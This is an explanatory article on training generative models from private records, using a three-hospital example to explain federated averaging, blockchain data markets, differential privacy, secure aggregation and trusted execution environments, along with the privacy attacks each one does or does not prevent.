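# Training generators on private records through federated learning and blockchain-based data markets

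## Why records stay where they are, and how a model can still learn from them

Federated learning and blockchain-based data markets let developers train a machine-learning model on records that stay with their holders. In federated learning, the developer sends the model to the record holders, and each sends back only the changes its records made to the model. A blockchain-based data market uses a ledger, which many computers maintain together, to track who may use which dataset and to trigger payment. Both are meant for data that people have good reason to guard, such as hospital files, bank transactions and what they type into their phones.

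A generator is a model that produces new text, images or records resembling its training data. Chatbots generate text. Foresight, which researchers at University College London and King's College London developed with English health service data, generates medical histories. According to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, it learns to predict the next event in a patient's history from the earlier ones, much as ChatGPT predicts the next word of a sentence. Such a model can continue a real history. In principle, it can also start from nothing and write the history of a patient who never existed. That history is a synthetic record, meaning a record that comes from a generator instead of a real person.

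Synthetic records appeal to hospitals because researchers and software testers could work with them without opening real files. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of making them. One avoids the real records by running a simulation, using a public stand-in (the Enron emails in place of customers' emails), or asking a general-purpose chatbot to invent examples. The other starts from the real records, for instance by training a generator on them and then drawing as many new records as needed. Using real records makes the results much more faithful, but it also brings back the privacy problem. Ponomareva and colleagues call it a "common and dangerous misconception" that synthetic data is inherently private, because generators can memorise training examples and produce near-copies of them.

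### Why nobody can simply collect the records

Suppose three hospitals, holding 100, 300 and 600 patient records for one rare disease, want to train a model together that generates synthetic ones. Claire Little and colleagues at the University of Manchester reviewed research on this kind of joint project in 2023. According to *New collaborative method for producing combined synthetic datasets* in the International Journal of Population Data Science, they found the field promising but at an early stage, with privacy questions that need answers before anyone should trust the method.

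The law is the first obstacle to copying all 1,000 records into one database. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats medical data as a special category with its own legal regime. In a joint report with the European Data Protection Supervisor, the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD, 2025) observes that this regime and the small number of cases at each hospital together make large medical datasets hard to assemble. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) adds cost as another obstacle.

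Consent is a separate difficulty, and it arose with the Foresight model, which was trained on the de-identified records of about 57 million people in England, inside the health service's own secure data environment. NHS England paused the project in June 2025. A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners had objected that nobody had told it an AI model was being trained on family doctors' data collected for COVID-19 research, according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). The objection was to how the data was used, so keeping the records secure did not resolve it. Removing the names did not fully resolve it either, because experts warned that even anonymised health records can identify people, as Ball (2025) reported in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*.

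A central database also increases the risk of theft because it is a single target. AEPD notes that without one, a breach is very unlikely to expose all the personal data behind a model. Banks also have a commercial reason to keep their transactions, since sharing them may reveal information about their customers to a competitor. Phones hold things that nobody would knowingly upload. The Google researchers McMahan, Moore and colleagues, who proposed federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), pointed out that the training data for a better keyboard is everything people type, including passwords and private messages. Public text such as Wikipedia is a poor substitute because people write it differently from how they chat.

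### One round of federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues called their method federated averaging. The record holders that take part are the participants, and the server that runs the process is the coordinator. A model's parameters, which the formulas call $w$, are the numbers that determine its behaviour. A round goes like this:

1. The coordinator picks the participants for the round and sends each of them the current shared model, $w_t$.
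2. Each participant trains its copy on its own records, one small batch at a time. For each batch $b$ it computes the gradient of the error, $\nabla \ell(w; b)$, which is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and takes a small step the other way: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$. The number $\eta$ sets the size of the step.
3. Each participant sends back its trained copy or, equivalently, its update, meaning the difference between that copy and the model it received.
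4. The coordinator averages the copies, giving each participant a weight in proportion to its number of records.
5. The coordinator sends out the new shared model, and the next round begins.

Step 4 in symbols, for $K$ participants where participant $k$ has $n_k$ records and all of them together have $n$:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

After local training, one parameter in the three hospitals' generator might be 1.0 in the first hospital's copy, 2.0 in the second's and 3.0 in the third's. The weights are 100/1,000, 300/1,000 and 600/1,000, so the new shared value is 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 3.0 = 2.5. A plain average would give 2.0. Averaging the updates gives the same result as averaging the values. If the round started from 2.0, the hospitals report changes of −1.0, 0 and +1.0, the weighted average is +0.5, and the shared value again moves to 2.5.

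Besides being fair to the big hospital, the weights make averaging equivalent to training on pooled records in a simple case. Suppose each hospital takes one step using all its records at once, and call its average gradient $g_k$. The weighted average of the three copies is then $w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} g_k$. The sum is the average gradient over all 1,000 records, so the result is exactly the model that one step on a pooled database would produce.

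Training this way takes a great many rounds, and each one means sending the model back and forth. Federated averaging therefore lets participants take many local steps between rounds. With one pass over the data in batches of ten, the three hospitals take 10, 30 and 60 steps before their models are averaged. McMahan and colleagues found that this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. However, the result no longer exactly matches pooled training. If the third hospital treats mostly children, its copy becomes more specialized to children over those 60 steps, and the average of the three specialized copies may not work well for anyone. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), Avent, Kairouz and colleagues conceded that theory did not fully explain why the method works as well as it does.

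A common starting point clearly helps. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits, each network on its own 600 images, and then averaged the two. The average did better on the full training set than either network alone when both had started from the same random values, but it did badly when they had started from different ones. Step 1 of every round gives the participants that shared start.

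### Three hospitals or a billion phones

Researchers usually split federated training into two settings, which they call cross-silo (organisations) and cross-device (phones and other gadgets). Avent and colleagues give these typical characteristics:

| | Organisations | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2 to 100 | up to 10 billion |
| Availability | almost always reachable | only a fraction at any time; 5% or more drop out mid-round |
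| Repeat participation | can join every round and keep notes between rounds | each phone probably joins once |
| Identity | the coordinator knows each one by name | the coordinator does not address phones individually |

A typical phone project picks 50 to 5,000 devices per round and runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. Google has trained next-word prediction for its Android keyboard this way, and Apple has trained speech recognition for Siri. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), an interview study of cross-silo practitioners, places the most prominent production systems among the phone projects. In cross-silo projects, which run among organisations, hospitals study brain tumours and banks look for fraud.

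The gap matters for generators because phones are weak computers. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) put the practical limit at models with millions of parameters, when large language models already had billions. A hospital can buy a bigger server. Google instead has phones upload their data in encrypted form to a data centre, where protected hardware does the training, as *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes. The company still calls this federated learning. Its 2019 definition required raw data to stay with the participant, but its 2024 definition requires only that participants keep control over their data and over what programs may do with it. The term therefore no longer guarantees that a user's data stayed on the phone.

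### Who may use the data, and who gets paid

Federated averaging determines where the computing happens, but not who agreed to it or who profits. If a drug company wants to train on the three hospitals' records, someone has to grant permission and someone has to divide the fee. In a data market, holders sell access to their datasets. One company could run such a market on an ordinary database if everyone trusted it to keep accurate accounts. A blockchain is for participants who don't trust a single company to do this. *Blockchain Technology Overview*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a blockchain as a digital ledger with no central repository, which many computers keep jointly and in which no single party can alter a past entry in normal operation.

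A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that carries out agreed steps automatically. For the three hospitals, it might hold the terms (cancer research only, for two years, at 10,000 euros), check that the buyer has paid, log the permission, and pay out 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 euros in proportion to the records. The records should stay off the blockchain, because every computer with a copy of it would also hold them and nobody could delete them. The buyer may instead get the right to run an approved program on the data where it is stored, an arrangement known as compute-to-data. AEPD counts federated learning as an application of the same idea, so a contract can handle access and payment while federated training produces the model. Payment and a logged permission don't show that the records are accurate, or that the finished generator won't reveal them.

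### Who might learn something they should not

Avent and colleagues sort the possible snoopers by what each can see. For the three hospitals there are five to consider.

- The coordinator receives every update in every round. If it is "honest but curious", it follows the rules and studies what arrives. A malicious coordinator also tampers with the training.
- The other participants get the new shared model each round, and a hospital can compare it with the previous one and with its own contribution.
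- The operator of the machine, perhaps a cloud company that rents out the server, may be able to read the server's memory even when the coordinator is honest.
- The buyer of the model has all its parameters and can probe them for as long as it likes.
- Anyone who sees the output, such as a researcher who downloads synthetic records, can search it for traces of real patients.

Someone can do harm without seeing a person's whole record. *Privacy considerations for LLMs and other AI models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on data about people with substance abuse problems. Anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training data learns that the neighbour has such a problem.

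### Hiding the inputs and limiting the output

The coordinator, the other hospitals and the cloud company can watch some part of the training, while the buyer and the researcher see only the final output. Privacy specialists therefore distinguish two protections. Input privacy, as NIST's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* defines it, keeps an adversary from learning anything about what goes into the computation, which in federated training means the updates. Output privacy limits what the finished model reveals about the training data. Avent and colleagues describe this as the difference between *how* a result is computed and *what* is computed.

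Federated averaging by itself guarantees neither input privacy nor output privacy. The records stay where they are, but the updates can reveal the records they were computed from. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), a survey of the field, states that collaborative learning in its native form offers no formal privacy guarantee. For input privacy, engineers add secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the coordinator see only the sum of the updates, or a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor. For output privacy, the main tool is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the result.

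*Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) defines input privacy to mean that colluding parties must learn nothing about the others' inputs beyond what follows from their own inputs and the output. With three hospitals, that exception can reveal a lot. Suppose the encryption is perfect and everyone sees only the average, 2.5, and the record counts, which total 1,000. The first two hospitals can multiply these to get 2,500, subtract their own contributions of 100 and 600, and divide the remaining 1,800 by the third hospital's 600 records to get its exact value, 3.0. They can do this without breaking the encryption or violating the definition. Among 5,000 phones, the same subtraction would require 4,999 of them to collude, so secure aggregation protects small federations less than large ones.

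The finished generator is a bigger privacy risk. If it has memorised a patient's file, it can reproduce that file for anyone who uses it, however well the hospitals hid their updates. For this reason, *SoK* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026), a survey of methods that combine cryptography with differential privacy, leaves out work that relies on secure aggregation alone. Differential privacy alone is not enough either. If the hospitals gave all 1,000 records to a trusted company that trained the generator with differential privacy, the output would reveal little about any patient, but the company would have every record.

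The article on privacy in AI systems lists making synthetic records as a technique for output privacy, alongside adding noise and suppressing fields. Ponomareva and colleagues are more careful, and the evidence of memorisation favours their view. A synthetic record is the output of a model trained on real records, so it needs output privacy itself before it can provide any.

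## What differential privacy, secure aggregation and secure hardware guarantee

Differential privacy (DP), the main tool for output privacy, is a property of the training procedure, not of the finished model. A procedure has it if every possible output would have been almost as likely without any one of the records. To make this exact, call two datasets neighbours if they are identical except that one of them contains one extra record. A procedure $M$ that involves some randomness satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-DP if, for all neighbours $D$ and $D'$ (either way round) and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

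$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. The number $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. If both are zero, the two probabilities are equal, so the output cannot depend on the records and a generator would learn nothing from them.

### A bet on one patient

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether Anna's file was among the 1,000 that the three hospitals used. The definition has to hold even in the worst case, in which the attacker already has the other 999 files and a copy of Anna's, and lacks only the fact of whether hers was in the training data. The attacker starts with some probability $p$ that it was and then studies the finished generator. Bayes' rule turns the definition into a ceiling on the attacker's new probability, which Kazan, Sharma and colleagues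 (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, use to explain privacy budgets to people outside the field:

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,e^{-\varepsilon}}$$

In betting terms, the generator can multiply the attacker's odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Even odds become at most 2.7 to 1 at $\varepsilon = 1$, which is 73% certainty, and at most 2,981 to 1 at $\varepsilon = 8$, which is 99.97%. The starting point matters as well:

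| Budget | Starting at 50% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 52% | 11% | 1.1% |
| ε = 1 | 73% | 23% | 2.7% |
| ε = 5 | 99.3% | 94% | 60% |
| ε = 8 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 97% |

Some critics object that people care about absolute risk rather than the ratio. An increase from 1% to 2.7% nearly triples the attacker's suspicion but still leaves it small. Kazan and colleagues address this by also bounding the difference. At $\varepsilon = 1$, an attacker's suspicion can rise by at most about 24 percentage points, and the largest rise occurs when it starts at 38%.

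Ponomareva and colleagues report that practitioners consider values of $\varepsilon$ below ten reasonable and values below one strong, although the bottom rows of the table look alarming. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) considers an attacker who wrongly accuses only one outsider in 1,000 of having been in the data. At $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, this attacker can correctly identify at most 0.27% of the people who were in it. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the same formula gives a limit above 100%, which rules out nothing, and the paper calls the constraint "nearly vacuous".

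Differential privacy (DP) with a large epsilon can still defend against membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. This is partly because of the noise itself and partly because real attackers rarely know every record but one. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) proves tighter limits for attackers who know less. Those limits depend on an assumption about the attacker's knowledge, and avoiding such assumptions was the reason for using DP.

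### What δ lets through

Most private training uses Gaussian noise, which is drawn from a bell curve. The curve extends without limit, so in rare cases the noise takes an extreme value that reveals more than any fixed $\varepsilon$ allows. The $\delta$ in the definition covers these cases.

A program that independently publishes each patient's complete file with probability $\delta$, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0$. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore advise a $\delta$ below $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of people, for instance $1/n^{1.1}$. For 1,000 patients that is about 0.0005, and the program would still have a 39% chance of exposing at least one file. At $\delta = 10^{-10}$, the chance would be one in ten million. Gaussian noise does not fail in this all-or-nothing way, but it can satisfy the same definition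 as the file-publishing program, so small datasets need a much smaller $\delta$ than the rule of thumb gives.

Kazan and colleagues show that the ceiling on the attacker's belief needs a caveat when $\delta$ is above zero, and that $\delta$ is not the probability that the $\varepsilon$ guarantee fails, though people often explain it that way. Their example is a survey that asks employees whether their manager supports them, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 10^{-7}$. If $\delta$ were zero, a manager who thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain employee answered "no" would be certain to end up between 48% and 52%. With $\delta = 10^{-7}$, Kazan and colleagues can prove that this holds with at least 99% probability, not the 99.99999% that the common explanation implies.

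### Training with clipped and noisy gradients

The standard recipe for private training is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. It changes ordinary training in a few places:

1. The trainer picks a random batch of records and computes a separate gradient for each record.
2. The trainer clips each gradient. If its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a limit $C$, the trainer shrinks it to length $C$. With $C = 1$, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). Shorter gradients stay as they are.
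3. The trainer adds up the clipped gradients.
4. The trainer adds Gaussian noise to every entry of the sum. The noise has standard deviation $\sigma C$, where $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier.
5. The trainer divides by the batch size $B$ and takes the usual step with the result.
6. The trainer works out how much of the privacy budget the round has spent.

Steps 2 to 5 fit in one formula, where $g_i$ is the gradient for record $i$ and $I$ means that each entry gets its own independent noise:

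$$\bar g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i \rVert / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

Clipping guarantees that no record, however unusual, moves the sum by more than $C$, so the noise can be made large enough to hide a shift of that size. In federated training, the participant clips its whole update instead of individual gradients.

Step 6 is the hard part, because training goes over the same records again and again. The simplest rule adds up the budgets, so 1,000 rounds at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ cost at most $\varepsilon = 10$. This is too pessimistic. It assumes that the noise favours the attacker as much as possible in every single round. Over many rounds good and bad luck partly offset each other, and a better theorem, advanced composition, gives for $k$ rounds

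$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{2k \ln(1/\delta')}\;\varepsilon + k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)$$

at the price of adding an extra $\delta'$ to the total $\delta$. With $\delta' = 10^{-5}$, the 1,000 rounds cost about 1.6 instead of 10.

For Gaussian noise there is a more convenient measure, zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP). It starts from the privacy loss $Z$, the logarithm of how much likelier the actual output was with Anna's record than without it. Where $(\varepsilon, 0)$-DP keeps $Z$ between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ every time, zCDP limits how often and how far $Z$ can stray. A procedure satisfies it with budget $\rho$ if, for every $\alpha > 1$,

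$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{(\alpha-1)Z}\right] \le e^{\alpha(\alpha-1)\rho}$$

The $\rho$ of successive rounds simply add up. If the hospitals use all 1,000 records in every round with noise multiplier $\sigma$, each round costs $\rho = 1/(2\sigma^2)$. At $\sigma = 50$ that is 0.0002, so 1,000 rounds cost $\rho = 0.2$. To compare this with other systems, one converts it at the end:

$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

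For $\delta = 10^{-10}$, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is 23.03, so $\varepsilon = 0.2 + 2\sqrt{4.605} \approx 4.5$. The same training run has $\varepsilon \approx 3.2$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$, so an $\varepsilon$ reported without its $\delta$ does not mean much.

An $\varepsilon$ of 4.5 alone would allow an attacker's confidence to rise from 50% to 98.9%. However, Gaussian noise satisfies the definition for a range of $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ pairs at once, and together they limit the attacker much more than any single pair does. With $\rho = 0.2$, the best possible attacker, starting from even odds, guesses Anna's membership correctly about 62% of the time, even if they know the other 999 files. This is the other reason why budgets that look useless in the table can still protect people.

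The noise added to the summed gradient does not depend on the number of patients, so averaging over more patients shrinks it. In the hospitals' case, the noise on the average gradient is 0.05$C$ per parameter. For a generator with a million parameters, the combined noise has length 50$C$, while the average gradient itself cannot be longer than $C$. With a million patients instead of 1,000, the noise would have length 0.05$C$. Three hospitals with a rare disease have few patients to average over, but they can use a smaller model, or start from one pretrained on public data and adjust only a few of its parameters.

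### Correlated noise for phones

In step 1 of DP-SGD, the trainer normally picks each batch at random. If the choice stays secret, an attacker doesn't know which rounds used Anna's record, so the privacy loss in each round is smaller. A hospital can draw random batches from its own database. A coordinator of phones cannot, because a phone takes part only when it is charging, idle and on an unmetered network, which depends on its owner's habits. Ponomareva and colleagues write that this practical obstacle led to another method, DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader), which doesn't need random selection and reduces the noise required by correlating it across rounds.

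After two rounds, the model is the starting model plus two updates, so it carries the noise of both. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent draws with variance 1. If the coordinator adds $z_1$ in round 1 and $z_2$ in round 2, the total noise is $z_1 + z_2$, with variance 2. If it instead adds $z_2 - \frac{1}{2}z_1$ in round 2, half of the first draw cancels and the total is $\frac{1}{2}z_1 + z_2$, with variance 1.25.

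An attacker can also use the correlation. Adding half of the first release to the second cancels $z_1$ and leaves a result that contains the second update plus half of the first. A phone that took part only in round 1 therefore leaves a trace in both rounds, and hiding it as well as before requires noise with 1.25 times the variance. This raises the total variance to 1.56, which is still below the 2 for independent noise, although the model after round 1 is somewhat noisier than it would have been. For a phone that took part in both rounds, the traces reinforce each other. Equal protection then requires a total variance of 4.06 with correlated noise and 4 with independent noise, so correlating the noise doesn't help.

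Real systems correlate the noise over thousands of rounds, and the budget still depends on how many times one phone takes part and how many rounds lie in between. Daly and colleagues describe how Google, in its earlier keyboard training, let a phone contribute only once in a fixed period, for example 144 hours, and calculated $\rho$ afterwards from the resulting number and spacing of participations.

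DP-FTRL has a weakness that DP-SGD lacks, because it relies on a record of past noise and of who took part when. Takagi and Hasegawa (2025), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, point out that a dishonest coordinator could run the same round several times with different phones, use the correlations in the noise to work out the earlier noise, and subtract it to recover earlier updates. The phones would not notice, since each sees only its own part. The proof for DP-FTRL therefore assumes that the coordinator keeps its records honestly.

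### One visit, one patient or one hospital

All of this protects "one record", and someone has to decide what counts as a record. If it is a hospital visit and Anna came five times, a budget of $\varepsilon = 1$ per visit amounts to $\varepsilon = 5$ for Anna. A generator might learn what the five visits have in common. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of a customer who mentions the same bank account number in many chats with a bank's assistant. Protecting each chat may not protect the number. They recommend protecting people, or larger units, whenever possible.

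Differential privacy can protect each person only if the system knows which records belong to whom. In practice, systems protect accounts or devices, so a person with two accounts gets twice the privacy budget, which means a weaker guarantee. Similarly, if five relatives each write about one family member's illness, that fact gets about five times the budget of a fact that only one of them mentions.

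A hospital may want to hide whether it took part at all. Differential privacy allows this if the whole hospital is treated as one record, but the noise must then mask the combined effect of its 600 patients on the model. Ponomareva and colleagues say that private fine-tuning of large language models typically needs tens of thousands of protected units. Many datasets include that many patients, but hardly any include that many hospitals. With only three hospitals, any noise strong enough to hide one would leave nothing useful from the other two.

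Published guarantees also differ in which datasets they compare. Some consider adding or removing a record, as above, and others replacing one record with another, which is roughly twice as strong a condition for the same $\varepsilon$. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) gives bounds on how an attacker's belief changes under the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ form of the replacement version, and states that nobody had worked them out before.

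DP for individuals does not hide facts about groups, even when the guarantee holds perfectly. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* explains that if a medical study shows that smoking causes cancer, anyone who knows that Mr. S smokes can conclude that he has a raised risk of cancer. The finding would be the same whether or not he took part, and DP limits only what an attacker learns because of his record. In the hospitals' case, a generator with patient-level DP may reveal that one hospital's patients die more often than the others', provided the records or the prompts distinguish the hospitals. That could embarrass the hospital or help a competitor without breaking any patient's guarantee.

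### As many synthetic records as anyone wants

Once a training procedure satisfies DP, nothing that anyone does with the resulting model can weaken the guarantee, as long as they do not go back to the real records. This property is called post-processing, and its proof takes one line. Let $f$ be any computation on the finished model, such as drawing 10,000 synthetic patients from it, and let $T$ be the set of models that $f$ turns into a result in $S$. Then

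$$\Pr[f(M(D)) \in S] = \Pr[M(D) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D') \in T] + \delta$$

which is the original guarantee again. (If $f$ is itself random, the same line holds for each outcome of its randomness.) The hospitals can therefore generate a million synthetic patients, publish them all, and let others train further models on them, for the one budget they spent on training. They can also publish the synthetic records and delete the generator, which leaves an attacker less to study.

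Methods that leave the model unchanged and add noise to its answers can generate only a limited amount of text, because each new word weakens the privacy guarantee. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that at $\varepsilon = 10$ such a method turns about 1,000 private examples into about 25 synthetic texts of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) each.

Every further use of the real data uses more of the privacy budget. If the hospitals want to keep only the synthetic patients that most resemble the real ones, the comparison needs its own share of the budget because it uses the real records, for instance $\varepsilon = 1$ out of 10, with 9 left for training. The guarantee also covers only the data that the private procedure handled. If the hospitals start from a language model trained on web pages without DP, the people on those pages get no protection.

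Post-processing also determines where the noise has to go in a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two models against each other. The generator produces records, and the critic, usually called the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator uses the critic's feedback to make its records harder to distinguish. Only the critic handles real records, so if its training satisfies DP, everything the generator learns from it is post-processing, and the generator needs no noise of its own. In a federated version, the hospitals can train the critic on their records and the coordinator can train the generator.

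The noise slows down only the critic, which upsets its balance with the generator. Ponomareva and colleagues report that results improved greatly when the critic took many steps, in some cases more than 50, for each generator step. GS-WGAN instead trains the critic without noise and adds noise to the signal the critic sends to the generator. The critic then has no privacy guarantee, so it must not be released.

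A privacy proof holds only if the program does what the proof assumes. The image generator DPGEN was presented as differentially private, but other researchers later showed that it was not, because it leaked information in several places. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, written by Near, Darais and colleagues and published by NIST as official guidance, warns that differential privacy does not necessarily protect the stored records from theft, and that the noise distorts results for small groups more than for large ones.

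### Who adds the noise

In the setup described so far, one party collects the clipped updates, sums them and adds noise. This is called central DP. NIST notes that it gives the most accurate results for a given privacy budget, because noise is added only once, but that it requires a trusted party who sees everything before adding the noise.

With local DP, each participant adds enough noise to protect its own data before sending anything. *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, by the privacy blogger Ted, gives the example of a survey on illegal drugs. Each person secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully on heads. On tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A drug user says "yes" with probability 75% and a non-user with probability 25%. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so $\varepsilon = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$, and a single "yes" doesn't prove that someone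 uses drugs. If 400 of 1,000 people say "yes", about 250 of those answers came from the second toss. The other 150 came from the roughly 500 people who answered truthfully, which suggests that about 30% use drugs.

Local noise reduces accuracy more as the number of participants grows. If 10,000 phones each add the noise that a trusted coordinator would have added once, the sum has 100 times as much noise, because independent noise grows with the square root of the number of sources. Ponomareva and colleagues say that matching the accuracy that $n$ people give under central DP takes $n^2$ people under local DP, and they call local DP for whole users impractical on phones. Three hospitals can each run DP-SGD on their own patients with only 1.7 times as much noise in the sum, and they then don't have to trust the coordinator with raw updates. Each patient's privacy budget is that of the hospital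 that treated them, or the sum of both budgets if two hospitals did.

Distributed DP falls between central and local DP. If the sum needs noise with variance 100 and there are 100 phones, each phone adds noise with variance 1. That is far too little to protect a single phone's update, but the combined noise is enough for the sum. The coordinator must therefore never see the individual updates, and secure aggregation hides them. The guarantee also depends on enough phones adding their noise. If 20 phones drop out, the variance falls to 80. If an attacker controls 90 phones and they add no noise, it falls to 10.

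### Masks that cancel

Suppose the three hospitals have updates of 4, 7 and 9 for one parameter, and the coordinator should learn only that the total is 20. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

| | True update | Masks | Sent to the coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 4 | +5 (with B), +12 (with C) | 21 |
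| Hospital B | 7 | −5 (with A), +3 (with C) | 5 |
| Hospital C | 9 | −12 (with A), −3 (with B) | −6 |
| Sum | 20 | 0 | 20 |

With small masks like these, the coordinator could still make a rough guess at the true values. Real protocols therefore turn the updates into whole numbers and count in a circle, like a clock. If the circle has 100 positions, −6 becomes 94, and the three messages add up to 120, which wraps around to 20 again. When the masks are random numbers from the entire circle, each message is equally likely to be any number on the circle, whatever the true update was.

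The hospitals can agree on the masks without meeting. Each publishes a public key through the coordinator. Using a standard method called Diffie–Hellman key exchange, any two hospitals can then compute the same secret, each from its own private key and the other's public key. The coordinator sees only the public keys, so it cannot compute the secret. A pseudorandom generator then expands that short secret into a mask as long as the update.

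Dropouts complicate the protocol. If hospital C disappears before sending its message, the coordinator has 21 + 5 = 26, with the masks +12 and +3 left uncancelled. To prepare for this, every participant splits its secret into pieces at the start and gives one to each of the others. *Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2021) describes a version in which any half of the participants can together rebuild a secret, but fewer cannot. The remaining participants hand over their pieces of C's secret, and the coordinator uses them to work out that C's masks came to 15. Subtracting 15 from 26 leaves 11, the correct sum of 4 and 7.

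This recovery step can expose a participant's update. If C was only slow, its message of −6 may arrive after the coordinator has learned its masks, and the coordinator can then compute −6 + 15 = 9. Each participant therefore adds a second mask, known only to itself, and splits that into pieces as well. The others reveal the pieces of a participant's shared masks if it dropped out, or of its private mask if it stayed, but never both. According to *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Google's original protocol takes five rounds of messages: publishing keys, sharing the pieces, sending the masked updates, checking that everyone has the same list of survivors, and unmasking. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) applies the same design to recordings of brain activity.

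With secure aggregation, a coordinator that follows the protocol provably learns only the sum of the updates. The proof assumes that the encryption is secure and that too few participants collude with the coordinator to rebuild other participants' secrets. The protocol doesn't hide the sum or the resulting model, so if three hospitals take part, two can collude to find the third's update by subtracting their own. A coordinator that can invent participants can do this without accomplices, by grouping one real phone with thousands of fake ones whose updates it knows. Adding noise to the sum protects against both attacks, but in distributed differential privacy, where each participant adds part of the noise, the fake phones can leave out their share.

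Secure aggregation is a special case of multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a result from their private inputs and learn only the result. Another such protocol uses two servers instead of masks between participants. On the same circle of 100, hospital A splits its 4 into 61 and 43, B splits its 7 into 15 and 92, and C splits its 9 into 88 and 21. Each hospital sends one number of its pair to each server. The first server's numbers add up to 64 and the second's to 56, and these two totals add up to 20. Neither server learns anything alone, but the two could recover every hospital's input if they combined their numbers, so privacy depends on who runs them.

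Multiparty computation can handle more than sums. For tables of data, researchers have used it to replace the trusted party that measures the real records and adds the noise, so that no single computer has the exact counts. The servers in such protocols can add without communicating, since each works on its own numbers, but they must exchange messages to multiply, and training a large generator takes an enormous number of multiplications.

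### Sealed processors that can prove what they run

In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor encrypts a region of memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it, even with full control of the operating system. AMD and Intel both sell processors that can do this. Programs inside the TEE work on unmasked data at nearly normal speed, which makes complicated training much more practical than with multiparty computation.

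Encryption alone would not help the hospitals, because they also need to know which program will receive their data. Remote attestation lets them check this. The processor computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The hospital checks the signature, confirms that the fingerprint matches the program it approved, and only then sends the key that decrypts its records.

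Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe how Google built a larger system on this, which Daly and colleagues have since extended to training. A phone may upload its data days before any program processes it, so it cannot check that program itself. Instead it checks a key service, which also runs in a TEE:

1. The phone downloads an encryption key and verifies that it comes from the genuine key service.
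2. The phone confirms that a public log lists the software of the key service and the access policy, a document that names the programs allowed to process the data and the privacy budget they must respect.
3. The phone encrypts its data, attaches the policy and uploads both.
4. Later, a TEE asks for the decryption key. The key service checks its attestation and hands over the key only if the policy names that program.
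5. The program trains or counts, adds noise, and releases the result.

The source code is public, so anyone can compile it and check whether the fingerprint matches the log. Outsiders can therefore verify that noise goes into every result without relying on Google's word. However, attestation proves only which program runs. Daly and colleagues leave it to the program's author to ensure that its output is sufficiently anonymous, so somebody has to read the code. A TEE can run ordinary federated averaging exactly as attested and still release a model that has memorised many patient files.

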